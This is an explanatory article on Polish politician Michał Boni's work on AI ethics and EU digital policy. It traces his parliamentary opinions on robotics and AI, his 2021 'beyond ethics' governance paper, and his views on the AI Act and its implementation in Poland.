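# Michał Boni on AI ethics and European digital policy

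## Who is Michał Boni, and what did he do on digital policy in the European Parliament?

Michał Boni (born 1954 in Poznań) is a Polish politician and policy writer. He was Poland's first Minister of Administration and Digitization, from 2011 to 2013, and a Member of the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019. Since then he has written and lectured on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at SWPS University in Warsaw and as a Senior Research Associate at the Wilfried Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

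His background is in labour policy and government strategy. He studied at the University of Warsaw and lectured there for many years in the Department of Polish Culture. From 1980 he belonged to Solidarity, the trade union that became the main opposition to communist rule. According to the EPP Group's *Michał BONI*, he served in its national authorities from 1989. He became Minister of Labour and Social Policy in 1991 and then, according to the Martens Centre's *Michał Boni*, led labour market reforms as a secretary of state until 1993. The Aspen Institute CE's *Michal Boni* also lists a doctorate from Warsaw and work as chief adviser to the labour minister between 1998 and 2000.

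Boni returned to the centre of government under Donald Tusk, prime minister from 2007 to 2014. He headed Tusk's strategic advisers and chaired the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers, which reviews draft policies before they reach the cabinet. In that post he prepared "Poland 2030", which the Martens Centre describes as the country's first long-term strategy since 1989. In November 2011 he took over the new digitization ministry.

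Two months later Poland had its first mass protest about the internet. On 26 January 2012 the government signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing copyright, trade marks and patents across borders. Critics feared that it would push internet providers to police their users, and thousands of people marched in Polish cities. Boni's ministry was responsible for internet policy. In early February Tusk suspended ratification and conceded that the government had consulted too little beforehand, and the European Parliament rejected the treaty that July. Boni's later stress on public participation may stem from this episode, but this is a guess, since neither his parliamentary texts on AI nor the Martens Centre's profile of him mentions ACTA.

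### Committees, and what his titles meant

Boni entered Parliament in July 2014 for Warsaw and sat with the EPP group, to which his party, Civic Platform, belongs. His European Parliament member page, *Michał BONI*, lists him as a full member of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), whose remit includes data protection, for the whole term. He was also a substitute throughout on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), which leads on much digital legislation. Substitutes can table amendments and draft reports, but they vote only in place of an absent colleague. From March 2017 he also sat on the constitutional affairs committee.

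He was a founding member of the Intergroup on the Digital Agenda for Europe, which Bruegel's *Michał Boni* describes as an informal, cross-party network of members, launched in December 2014. Intergroups bring members together with outside experts and companies but have no formal part in lawmaking, so his membership is better evidence of his interests and contacts than of his influence over any particular law. By 2018 he was also in charge of the digital agenda within the EPP group, according to his byline in *AI Strategy for Europe*, an issue of the magazine The European Files.

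Most of his formal output consisted of committee opinions. An opinion is one committee's advice to the committee that leads on a file and writes the text that goes to the full Parliament. The member who drafts the opinion is its rapporteur; shadow rapporteurs follow the file for the other political groups and negotiate over the wording. Parltrack's *5 Opinions of Michał BONI*, from an independent database of parliamentary activity, lists five that he drafted for LIBE, on the digital single market, the European Cloud Initiative, robotics, copyright, and industrial policy for AI. In all five, LIBE's concern was how a data-based economic policy led by another committee would affect people's rights and personal data.

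Boni was ITRE's rapporteur for Parliament's 2017 report on the "gigabit society" and 5G, a non-binding response to the Commission's plans for faster networks. He also writes about connectivity in his piece for The European Files, where he argues that AI can make industrial processes more efficient only if machines are connected to one another, and that this requires 5G.

Boni's role in the directive on re-use of public sector information is less clear. The 2019 version of the directive requires public bodies to open much of their data to others and to provide certain "high-value" datasets free of charge. The Martens Centre's profile of Boni calls him its "co-rapporteur", which is almost certainly wrong, because the directive had one rapporteur in Parliament, Neoklis Sylikiotis, a Cypriot member of the Left group. Boni probably worked on the file as a shadow rapporteur, which would have given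 him a place in the negotiations but not responsibility for the text. There is clearer evidence of his interest in the subject. "So, everything is about data", he wrote in 2018, explaining that AI systems improve as people give them more data of every kind to learn from.

### The 2017 resolution on robotics

Parliament's first broad statement on AI was a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, drafted it for the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). It asked the Commission to propose legislation on who should pay when a robot causes harm, and it set out ethical principles for people who design and use robots. The Commission could refuse but, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), it had to give its reasons.

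Boni drafted the LIBE opinion on the resolution but did not write the resolution itself. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) names him as the opinion's rapporteur and includes its full text. LIBE was an "associated" committee on the file, which gave its opinion more weight than usual on matters within its remit. The committee adopted the opinion in November 2016 by 47 votes to none, with two abstentions.

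LIBE based its opinion on fundamental rights. It said that robots and AI with built-in autonomy should be subject to robust principles, for example that a robot may not kill or harm humans and must obey humans and remain under their control. It also said that people must be able to understand how such systems collect and use personal data. LIBE wanted protection against emotional dependence on robots, especially for children, and measures to prevent mass surveillance. It repeated Parliament's demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, although the resolution was about civil uses.

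The opinion calls for a uniform, "horizontal" approach to regulation, meaning the same rules across transport, health, law enforcement and other sectors. It also recommends codes of conduct and other soft law (agreed standards without legal force) in areas where studies show that legislation would come too early. The two recommendations are compatible if the general rules are broad and the codes fill in the detail, but the opinion does not specify what each should cover.

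Parts of LIBE's advice closely match JURI's report. Both texts say that EU law should be "updated and complemented, where appropriate" by guiding ethical principles. The report also says that humans must keep control over intelligent machines at all times, and it warns that children, the elderly and people with disabilities may become emotionally attached to robots.

Boni was also EPP shadow rapporteur for ITRE's opinion on the same file, and he tabled amendments in both ITRE and JURI. Parltrack's *Activities of Michał BONI related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 35 of them, 18 to ITRE's draft opinion and 17 to JURI's draft resolution. Members often sign amendments jointly, so he may not have written every line alone, but the amendments are a better guide to his own position than a committee text is. They show that he generally wanted fewer new obligations and more consultation before any law.

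Three of the amendments match recitals (introductory clauses that give reasons) in JURI's report, and did not change what Parliament asked the Commission to do. The recitals state that any definition of robots and AI should be flexible and not hinder innovation, that robots in the workplace may create new liability questions and remove others, and that existing law on defective products and harmful actions already applies to damage caused by robots.

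Boni failed to add a more consequential recital, which would have reported the view of robotics researchers and innovators that it might be too early for a liability framework and that one could hold back innovation. JURI's report takes nearly the opposite position, calling it appropriate to start with civil liability. He also proposed deleting a paragraph that raised the possibility of requiring companies to report how much robots contributed to their results, for tax and social security purposes, and that urged member states to consider a general basic income. Another of his amendments would have deleted an annex requiring companies to disclose how many "smart robots" they used and how much they saved in social security contributions by using them in place of staff.

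The most disputed idea in the resolution was that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", with a legal duty to make good the damage they cause. Boni's amendment kept this as a "possibility" for the Commission to examine. Dita Charanzová, the Czech liberal who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, was blunter, telling the plenary that thinking of robots as human was "pure science fiction".

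The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), the verbatim record of the plenary debate on 15 February, includes Boni's speech, which came directly after Delvaux's. He asked for harmonised European standards and for "the possibility to register all artificial intelligence and have it monitored". He wanted designers to build in privacy and security from the moment they start work on an algorithm, and ethical guidance to help people avoid emotional dependence on robots. Boni said that "this is not the time for strong regulation" and preferred soft law, in the form of a code of conduct approved by everyone involved, together with existing laws adjusted to new problems. He opposed new taxes but wanted work on liability to continue. He also argued that programmes to help workers adapt, mentally as well as professionally, would be better than a basic income.

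Delvaux, the resolution's author, had just called for a rational debate on basic income, so Boni was directly disagreeing with her. He was also speaking more for himself than for LIBE, since the opinion he had come to present does not cover taxes, basic income or retraining. A monitored register of all AI would be a heavier intervention than JURI's proposal to register advanced robots in specific categories where necessary, and it is hard to see how a voluntary code could make such a register complete. Boni did not explain who would run it or what would count as AI.

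The plenary adopted the resolution the next day, without the call for a basic income. EU Reporter gives the result that Parliament announced, 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. A summary on Parltrack instead gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

### From soft law to audits: the 2019 resolution

In a September 2018 article in The European Files, Boni asks which areas "will need the strong rules" and which would do better with soft law, under which he includes co-regulation, self-regulation, codes of conduct and guidance. He leaves the question open, a small shift from his earlier position that the time for strong regulation had not come. Much of the article is about people. He argues that digital literacy has to cover attitudes as well as skills, because workers will have to learn to cooperate with AI, and societies with different cultural and religious values will disagree about what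 that cooperation should look like. He says trust depends on secure, transparent and explainable systems that protect privacy, qualities that "at the end will give us the control".

Three months later, on 10 December 2018, LIBE adopted his second opinion, on a European industrial policy for AI and robotics, by 30 votes to none with one abstention. The roll call in the European Parliament's *w sprawie kompleksowej europejskiej polityki przemysłowej w dziedzinie sztucznej inteligencji i robotyki* (2018), the Polish text of the opinion, lists Boni as voting in favour.

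This opinion is more concrete than the one on robotics. It calls for a regulatory framework for scrutinising algorithms and their effects, with independent auditors (the text mentions "software watchdogs") or regulators able to analyse AI systems' decisions. It also calls for developers to assess their systems often, according to risk, and for users to know how others use their data and when they are dealing with a machine. The opinion cites the right, already in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to ask for human intervention when an automated decision significantly affects a person. It also calls on the Commission to oppose autonomous weapons firmly in every EU framework.

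The opinion is more cautious about data than the magazine article, in which Boni had written that more data makes AI's results more precise. LIBE warned that even high-quality data can entrench existing discrimination if people use it carelessly, and that a prediction from accurate data is still only a statistical probability. It wanted representative samples and a more diverse workforce in computing, so that programmers' biases would be less likely to end up in the systems they build.

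One paragraph stresses the need to involve the public in developing AI, and therefore asks the Commission to publish, as open source, all algorithms, tools and technologies that public money has wholly or partly funded. This is a fairly narrow idea of involvement, because it would let people with the right expertise inspect publicly funded software but would not give citizens a say in whether or how an authority uses it.

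The opinion was not all Boni's own work, because a rapporteur writes the first draft and the committee then changes it. Its best-known passage lists five principles, including that robots are multi-use tools that no one should design mainly to kill or harm people, that humans are the responsible agents, and that some person must bear legal responsibility for every robot or AI system. According to Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Romeo FRANZ related to 2018/2088(INI)*, these principles came from Romeo Franz, a German Green. They closely follow principles that a group of British researchers wrote in 2010. Boni voted for the text that contained them, so he could accept them, but quoting them as his would be a mistake.

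Ashley Fox, a British Conservative, drafted the resolution itself for ITRE. Parltrack lists Algirdas Saudargas, a Lithuanian member, as the EPP's shadow rapporteur and does not name Boni among the plenary speakers. Parliament adopted the text on 12 February 2019 by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*.

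In the resolution, Parliament echoed LIBE's warning that malicious or negligent use of AI could threaten digital security and public safety. It called for accountable and transparent algorithms and for "ethics by design". It went further than LIBE on auditing, asking the Commission and member states to consider a European agency that would classify algorithms and their uses by potential harm, investigate suspected human rights violations, and approve or reject certain highly sensitive uses after checking their impact assessments. Yet it also advised caution about any comprehensive AI law and leaned towards sector-specific rules. This combination of strong supervision and doubt about a general law was close to Boni's position in 2017, when he wanted both a register and soft law.

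### The guidelines and the law that followed

Boni left Parliament in July 2019, after he failed to win re-election. His later writing on AI, including a 2021 paper for the Martens Centre, repeatedly refers to two EU texts, one of which was published just before he left.

In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. LIBE's second opinion had welcomed the group's work and asked the Commission to bring data protection authorities into it. Trustworthy AI, in the guidelines' sense, is AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group turned this into seven requirements:

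1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is reliable, resists attack and has a fallback if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the people responsible protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and explain the system's decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI.
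5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the results, outsiders can audit the system, and people harmed by it can obtain redress.

The guidelines were voluntary. They came with a list of questions for developers to ask about their own systems, but no authority checked the answers.

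The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding and sets duties for AI systems mainly according to the risk of their use. It bans the riskiest practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly as a result. High-risk systems include those used in areas that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, and those used as safety components in certain regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Some other systems have only a duty of openness. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds few or no obligations for most other uses.

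A general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, does not fit a scheme that regulates AI by its use, because its developer cannot know everything that others will build with it. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules during the negotiations. Developers must document how these models work, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

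## What did Boni mean by going "beyond ethics" in governing AI?

Boni used "beyond ethics" to mean that ethical principles for AI need to be backed by law, public oversight and regular checks. He makes this case in the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Governance: Going Beyond Ethics*, his 2021 research paper for the Martens Centre. The introduction is an outline of about 500 words, and the body of the paper may develop points that the outline leaves open.

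The Martens Centre presented the paper online on 29 April 2021, with Boni and Dimitar Lilkov, a researcher at the centre. The Commission had proposed the AI Act eight days earlier, and the centre's launch notice presents the paper alongside that proposal. Boni probably wrote the introduction before he saw the draft, since he still refers to "possible new legislative proposals". The introduction is therefore safer to read as a general case for better governance than as a verdict on the Commission's text.

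By the time Boni wrote about going "beyond ethics", governments, companies and international bodies had published many sets of AI principles, starting in the mid-2010s. Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, finds that they largely converge on principles like those in the EU's 2019 guidelines. Such agreement means little if nobody checks what the signatories do. Lilkov (2021), in *Regulating artificial intelligence in the EU*, notes that Chinese companies and government-affiliated think tanks have made similar commitments, and he doubts that these are tenable given China's human rights record. Stix (2021), who was coordinating the Commission's expert group on AI at the time, reports that critics of AI principles focused on how little anyone had implemented them.

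Boni still wants ethical principles to guide AI. He calls for a "human-centric and principled approach" and says that applying ethical rules in the design of AI is essential. His model includes binding rules as only one part of going "beyond ethics". Lilkov uses almost the same phrase more narrowly, writing that the Commission took "a clear step beyond ethics" when it proposed binding rules.

In 2017 Boni told Parliament that it was not the time for strong regulation, but in 2021 he said that Europe must "urgently" establish a framework. He stayed closer to his earlier position on how to build it, saying that lawmakers should revise existing law before considering new legislation and use tools that would not go out of date quickly.

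### Law, participation and validation

The governance model begins with law. Boni does not explain why, but one reason is that a company can abandon a voluntary principle when it becomes expensive, and a person harmed by the company's system cannot enforce that principle in court. Lilkov mentions a 2020 Dutch case about a system that gave people risk scores in order to police welfare. The court was able to rule against the system because it had law to apply.

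Boni also wants democratic oversight, through the "open and collaborative participation of all partners". The rest of the introduction suggests that these partners include businesses, workers, citizens and consumers as well as public institutions. This goes further than the open-source software he asked for in his 2018 committee opinion. But Boni does not say how much power the participants would have, which could range from answering an online consultation to voting on whether a city may buy an AI system.

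Others were working on the same combination. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Regulating AI* (2021), held on the day of Boni's launch, mentions a project to develop impact assessments and public participation for AI in public administration. *Governance of Responsible AI* (2022) also argues for moving from ethical guidelines towards a more active role for society.

The model's remaining element is the "validation of AI solutions by science and society". Scientific validation presumably means testing whether a system does what its developer claims. Social validation is harder to define, but it must include whether people accept the system's use. A system could pass one test and fail the other. The public might reject an accurate predictor of welfare fraud, for example, or like a health app that does not work. Boni gives no rule for such cases, and it is unclear whether he would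 require a system to pass both tests.

### Checking a system before, during and after use

The most concrete part of Boni's scheme concerns when AI systems are assessed. He describes the existing model as ex post assessment, which analyses a system's consequences, including unintended ones, once it is in use. He wants to add a "new" ex ante assessment, an impact study early in development. He also asks for evaluation of how AI systems function from day to day.

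Ex ante assessment was less new than Boni suggests. Since 2018 the GDPR has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. His version would presumably cover more, because an AI system can do harm without misusing anyone's data.

An impact assessment also differs from the check in the Commission's draft. As Lilkov explains, high-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment before entering the EU market. That procedure establishes whether a product meets the law's requirements. An impact assessment is more open-ended. It examines how the product is likely to affect people, and it does so early, when the developer can still change the design at low cost or give up the project.

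A hypothetical CV-screening tool illustrates how the stages would fit together. The example is not Boni's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company is building software to rank job applicants and plans to train it on ten years of an employer's hiring decisions.

An ex ante assessment would start with that plan. The software would learn to predict whom the employer used to hire, not who would do the job well. If managers had favoured men, the software would probably learn to do so too, even if the applications didn't state anyone's sex, because a gap in employment or the name of a women's sports club can reveal it. The assessors could test a prototype on 1,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. If it put 70 men and 30 women on a shortlist of 100, the selection rates would be 14% and 6%. The developer could then look for the cause, change the training data or the features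 the software uses, and test again before any applicant lost a job because of it.

Suppose the revised version passes and the employer starts to use it. Recruiters are expected to read the applications and treat the ranking as advice, and day-to-day evaluation would check whether they do. If the software's logs showed after six months that recruiters opened only one in fifty of the low-ranked CVs, the tool would in effect be making the decisions, without the human oversight that the developer had promised. An ex ante study could only have warned that this might happen.

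After a year, an ex post assessment might find that the tool ranks people with foreign qualifications too low because the test data contained few of them. It might also find that some applicants have learned to raise their ranking by copying phrases from the job advertisement.

Some effects would still be hard to see. An employer can see how well the people it hired are doing, but it can't tell how many good candidates the tool turned away unless it also interviews some of those with low scores. And if twenty employers use the same software, one person may be rejected by all of them for the same bad reason. Each employer's review would show only one rejection, so only someone with data from many employers, such as a regulator, could find the pattern.

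### What Boni says trustworthy AI requires

Boni names three conditions, each of which he introduces with the words "It will not be possible".

Boni says Europe needs a clear model for how data flows and how organisations collect and process it, one that fully respects fundamental rights and cybersecurity principles. Without this, he says, Europe cannot develop AI and gain its economic and social benefits. He thus presents data protection as a condition for developing AI, although the two can conflict. For example, to find out whether the CV tool discriminates by ethnicity, the developer would need to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity, which is among the data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

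Boni also calls for transparent rules for relations between the users of AI and the people who design, develop and deploy it. He asks for "symmetry of information" between them and gives practical schemes for explainability as an example. Complete symmetry is unrealistic, since a job applicant will never know as much about the software as its developer. Under a workable version, applicants would learn that software ranked them, what the main reasons were and how to challenge the result.

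Boni counts workers, citizens and consumers as users. In the Commission's draft, "user" meant the organisation that operates a system, so in hiring the user was the employer. A duty to inform only users in that sense would have left out the job applicant, who has the most to lose. Boni's wording protects more people on this point.

The remaining condition is that organisations assess risks and have mechanisms to manage them. Boni ties this to implementing AI's various functions accurately, which suggests he sees risk management as part of making AI work properly as well as a safeguard. He does not say how large a risk should make an organisation abandon a system.

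### The compromises

To achieve all this, Boni says, Europe needs compromises between EU institutions and stakeholders, between EU institutions and member states, and between political groups.

Boni lists businesses, citizens and consumers as stakeholders and says people's rights should be taken into account. Facial recognition shows how far apart the stakeholders' views could be. The Commission's draft banned police from using it in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for victims of crime. Lilkov reports that civil society campaigners wanted a stronger ban, and that EU data protection bodies objected that police could still analyse recorded footage. A compromise seems unlikely to satisfy people who think the practice violates a fundamental right.

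Boni wants "common and harmonised solutions" with member states. The economic argument is that a company should not have to satisfy different AI rules in every country. Common rules may still be enforced unevenly, however. Lilkov notes that several national data protection authorities struggled to enforce the GDPR because they lacked staff or money, and he expects that AI supervision could diverge in the same way.

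Boni complains that the political groups are "currently more focused on their differences than similarities". He had seen this himself in the 2017 dispute over basic income. He asks how Europe can reach these compromises quickly, but replies only that the answer is "multidimensional and complex" and that "we should be brave enough to pursue it". He says who has to agree, but doesn't say what any of them should give up.

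### Why COVID-19 made it urgent

Boni wrote the paper during the pandemic, which he calls "a real AI development game-changer". He had used similar words a year earlier in the title of a blog post, "COVID-19 and the digital game-changer momentum" (20 April 2020), listed in his Martens Centre profile. In the paper he argues that the pandemic has shown how useful AI can be against the disease, that "we cannot afford not to utilise it", and that the pandemic has also given momentum to the search for a way to govern AI.

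There is good support for the idea that the pandemic sped up AI adoption and data sharing. De Nigris, Gomez-Gonzales and colleagues (2020) conclude this in a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They add that the crisis amplified concerns about democracy and social inequality and exposed Europe's weakness in data and online platforms, which also fits Boni's call for a framework.

The evidence that AI had helped to fight the disease was much weaker. *Artificial Intelligence against COVID-19* (2020), an early review by the economist Wim Naudé, covers uses from early warnings to diagnosis and the search for treatments, and concludes that AI had not yet had much impact. In April 2020 it was perhaps too soon to tell, but a year later the results in diagnosis were still poor. The European AI Fund's *Tech and Covid grants synthesis* (2022) cites a review that Michael Roberts and his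 colleagues published in March 2021, the month before Boni's launch. It found that none of more than 300 papers on machine learning for COVID-19 had produced a tool good enough for clinical use. Many of the studies had introduced serious biases when they collected data, developed the system or analysed the results.

These failures weaken his claim about AI's usefulness but strengthen his case for validation. Researchers built the diagnostic tools quickly, under the pressure Boni describes, and an early check of the data could have caught many of the faults. His position has some tension, because he wants Europe to lose no time in developing AI but also to add a new stage of assessment. SME Europe's *Artificial Intelligence & Governance*, the programme of an event where Boni gave the main presentation, repeats that there is no time to lose. SME Europe is a business organisation linked to the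 EPP, and more assessment is likely to slow development, particularly for small companies.

### Which criticisms does the scheme answer?

Critics of the EU's trustworthy AI programme have raised several objections. The critics discussed here do not mention Boni, but his proposals can be tested against their objections.

Boni has a good reply to the complaint that principles go unimplemented. Law makes them enforceable, and repeated assessment gives developers and authorities specific tasks. But law can fail too. Guarini Global's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* (2021), a notice for a talk by the legal scholar Michael Veale, summarises his and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's analysis of the Commission's draft. They thought it sensible to have different rules for different levels of risk, but found that some provisions might do little to achieve their stated goals.

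Boni is more vulnerable to the criticism that industry has too much influence. Lilkov mentions allegations that companies had shaped the expert group's 2019 guidelines and that the result was "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to avoid real constraints. Stamboliev and Christiaens develop this criticism in *How Empty Is Trustworthy AI?* (2024), arguing that the meaning of "trustworthy AI" is loose enough for groups with conflicting aims to unite behind it, and that industry's demands prevail over ethics in the guidelines. Boni uses the term to name a shared goal and expects the parties to settle their differences by compromise. Wider participation might help, but companies can afford to send specialists to every meeting and most citizens' groups cannot. He proposes no remedy for this in the introduction, such as funding those groups or reserving seats for them.

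Veale had made a related point in 2020, when he argued that the expert group's policy recommendations paid too little attention to power and to the infrastructure AI depends on. Boni's assessments would examine one system at a time, so they could show that a CV tool is unfair but would not address the position of a company whose software or computing services most employers cannot do without.

Friends of Europe's *Europe's approach to AI governance* recommends starting with mandatory transparency and documentation, so that authorities can at least assess risky systems ex post, until the EU has the resources, expertise and political consensus for full ex ante verification. Boni, by contrast, wants both kinds of assessment and sets no order. The case for starting with documentation is strong where regulators are short of staff, but it means some people will be harmed before anyone looks at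 the records. For a tool that affects people's jobs, an early assessment by the developer, even an imperfect one, seems worth requiring from the start.

Boni doesn't say in the introduction who should do the assessing. Developers know their systems best but also have the strongest reason to approve them. His 2018 committee opinion was more specific, calling for independent auditors or regulators. Under the Commission's draft, as Lilkov describes it, either the provider or an independent "notified body" would carry out the conformity assessment, depending on the type of system. Providers would have assessed hiring tools themselves. Lilkov cites a study for the Commission that put the cost of compliance at close to €10,000 for one AI product, and up to €30,000 with extra staff or services, which helps to explain why lawmakers hesitated to require outside checks for every system.

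Boni also does not say who could stop a system after a bad assessment. The draft gave this role to national market surveillance authorities, which could "intervene in case AI systems generate unexpected risks". It also provided for fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Without such a power, the employer in the example could keep using its software even after an ex post report showed that it was turning away qualified people.

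## What does Boni think of the AI Act and of simplifying EU digital rules?

Boni defended the AI Act when Parliament approved it in March 2024, but he worried that companies would struggle to interpret it. By November 2025 he was arguing that the EU must simplify its digital rules soon.

Boni's comments on the Act appear in Poland Insight's *New AI Act needs implementation plan* (2024), an English-language report on the vote of 13 March. He says Europe needs rules for analysing the risks of particular AI applications, which he prefers to "a general discussion about artificial intelligence". He says that if an application is too risky, limits on its use may be necessary, and that if the risks are smaller, the company should test how it would affect people, society and the environment. He adds that AI ethics experts have already prepared such tests, presumably meaning the list of questions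 that came with the 2019 guidelines.

His main complaint is that many of the Act's articles are hard to interpret consistently. Lawmakers wrote them broadly to also cover risks nobody could yet foresee, and the articles would take effect in stages over up to three years. He therefore suggested that the Commission write an implementation plan, or that Poland write one during its presidency of the Council of the EU (where national ministers meet) in the first half of 2025. Where a provision was still unclear, he wanted a code of practice in which businesses would agree with users and other partners on a solution that "respects the spirit of the law".

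Boni did not share the fear in many industries that the Act would slow the AI market. He said many companies already used risk analysis and other mechanisms that the Act requires, but small firms would need advice on what the law means and whether the software they planned to use created any risk. His forecast is still untested. The Act's strictest duties do not yet apply, so the growth of AI since 2024 is little evidence of their effect on the market.

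### How many AI systems are high-risk?

Boni predicted that the Act would bring no radical change for most companies because, he said, "between 10 and 15 percent" of AI systems are high-risk and the other 85% "operate without any risk".

The first figure is close to the official one. In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission forecast that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. Nobody had yet had to apply the categories, and real systems turned out to be harder to classify. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 company systems under the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample was therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on how many of the unclear systems belonged in the category.

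This doesn't refute Boni's figure, because the sample was not representative and lawmakers later narrowed the high-risk category. Under the final Act, a system in a listed area such as hiring can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a single file format would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because the exception never covers systems that profile people. Providers have to make and document this judgement themselves, and the 40% of systems that appliedAI could not classify suggests that many will find it difficult. The study supports Boni's worry about unclear articles more than it supports his reassuring figure.

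The share of systems a law covers is also a poor measure of its reach, because a CV-ranking program counts as one system whether ten or ten thousand employers use it.

The claim that 85% of systems carry no risk is wrong, at least as worded in the English text. "High-risk" is a legal category, and a system outside it can still do harm or come with duties. Most systems count as "minimal risk", as the Polish data protection authority (UODO) notes in *Dlaczego musimy uregulować korzystanie ze sztucznej inteligencji* ("Why we must regulate the use of artificial intelligence"). But chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) come with transparency duties, and existing law applies to all systems.

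Suppose an online shop's chatbot invents a refund policy and shows one customer another customer's order. The system is not high-risk, but the transparency duty still applies, the GDPR covers the leaked order, and consumer law may cover the invented policy. If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose AI model, the model's developer also has duties, however the shop uses the model.

### What became of his proposals?

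No single implementation plan of the kind Boni wanted seems to have appeared. The European Commission came closest in April 2025, during Poland's presidency, with its AI Continent Action Plan, in Polish *Plan działania na rzecz kontynentu sztucznej inteligencji* (2025). The plan is mainly a strategy for making Europe a leader in AI, but it also announced a service desk to answer companies' questions about the Act. The desk now publishes an official timeline, which companies can use to check when a rule starts but not whether it covers their product, the harder part of Boni's problem.

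The Polish government proposed that the EU postpone the rules on high-risk systems. It also wanted joint guidelines from the EU's AI, data protection and fundamental rights bodies, common templates for impact assessments, and one portal for draft technical standards. The guidelines and templates would have achieved part of Boni's plan, but the postponement differs from what he asked for in 2024, which was help in meeting the timetable, not a delay.

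His suggestion about codes of practice fared better, although the Act already provided for them. In July 2025 the Commission published a code for general-purpose AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Boni had imagined businesses agreeing on solutions among themselves and with users, but 13 independent experts wrote this code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. Most of the large developers signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty, which Boni had hoped codes would remove.

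Signing the code also gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, explains that authorities must presume that a company following such a standard complies with the matching part of the Act. The code carries no such presumption, although the Commission presents it as a comparable tool. It also doesn't help the small firms Boni had in mind, because they mostly buy or adapt AI and don't train large models.

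Those firms may benefit more from Poland's own AI law, most of which took effect on 11 August 2026. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country has to set up authorities to enforce it. The Act's governance chapter had applied since August 2025, so Poland was about a year late. Its law creates a regulator, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI).

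In Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026), Gabriela Bar, a lawyer who specialises in AI, describes the problem in almost the same terms as Boni. She says companies often don't know how a very general rule applies to their particular system and business. The Polish law addresses this by letting them ask the regulator, KRiBSI, for an individual opinion. A company describes an AI system that it uses or plans to use, gives its own reading of the law and asks whether that reading is right. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in especially complicated cases. The opinion binds the regulator, and a company that follows it cannot suffer for doing so if the regulator later changes its position. KRiBSI must also publish the opinions without identifying details, so other companies can learn from them.

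This is close to the advice for small firms that Boni called for, but it goes further in one respect, because the company's own interpretation stands if KRiBSI misses the deadline. That protects companies from a slow regulator, but a new and busy office could accept a mistaken reading of the law because nobody had time to examine it. People who would be affected by the system have no obvious part in the procedure. They can complain to KRiBSI afterwards, under a national procedure that has been in force since 28 October 2026.

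The law also gives small and medium-sized companies free access to a regulatory sandbox, where they can test AI systems under supervision. The regulator, KRiBSI, has only just begun work. The Senate approved Pamela Krzypkowska as its head in September, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026). She stressed that she would be independent of the digital ministry, where she used to work, although the ministry still provides KRiBSI's administrative support. By early November KRiBSI had held its first meeting, opened its online services and begun recruiting members for a social council on AI.

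### The 2025 paper on deregulation

Boni argued for simplification in *The Polish Case of Deregulation*, a Martens Centre paper dated 30 November 2025. He opens by arguing that Europe must simplify its regulatory framework "in a relatively short time" if it wants a competitive economy. The introduction covers the EU's digital rules as a whole and does not mention the AI Act.

He starts his list of problems with gold-plating, which means adding national requirements beyond what an EU law demands. If an EU law requires one report a year and a national parliament requires four, a company in that country does extra work, and a company active in several countries has to learn several versions of the same rule. Boni says this undermines the single market. Gold-plating is not a very convincing explanation of the AI Act's problems, because it mostly affects directives, which set a goal and leave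 each country to write its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, with the same text everywhere, so national parliaments have less room to add to it.

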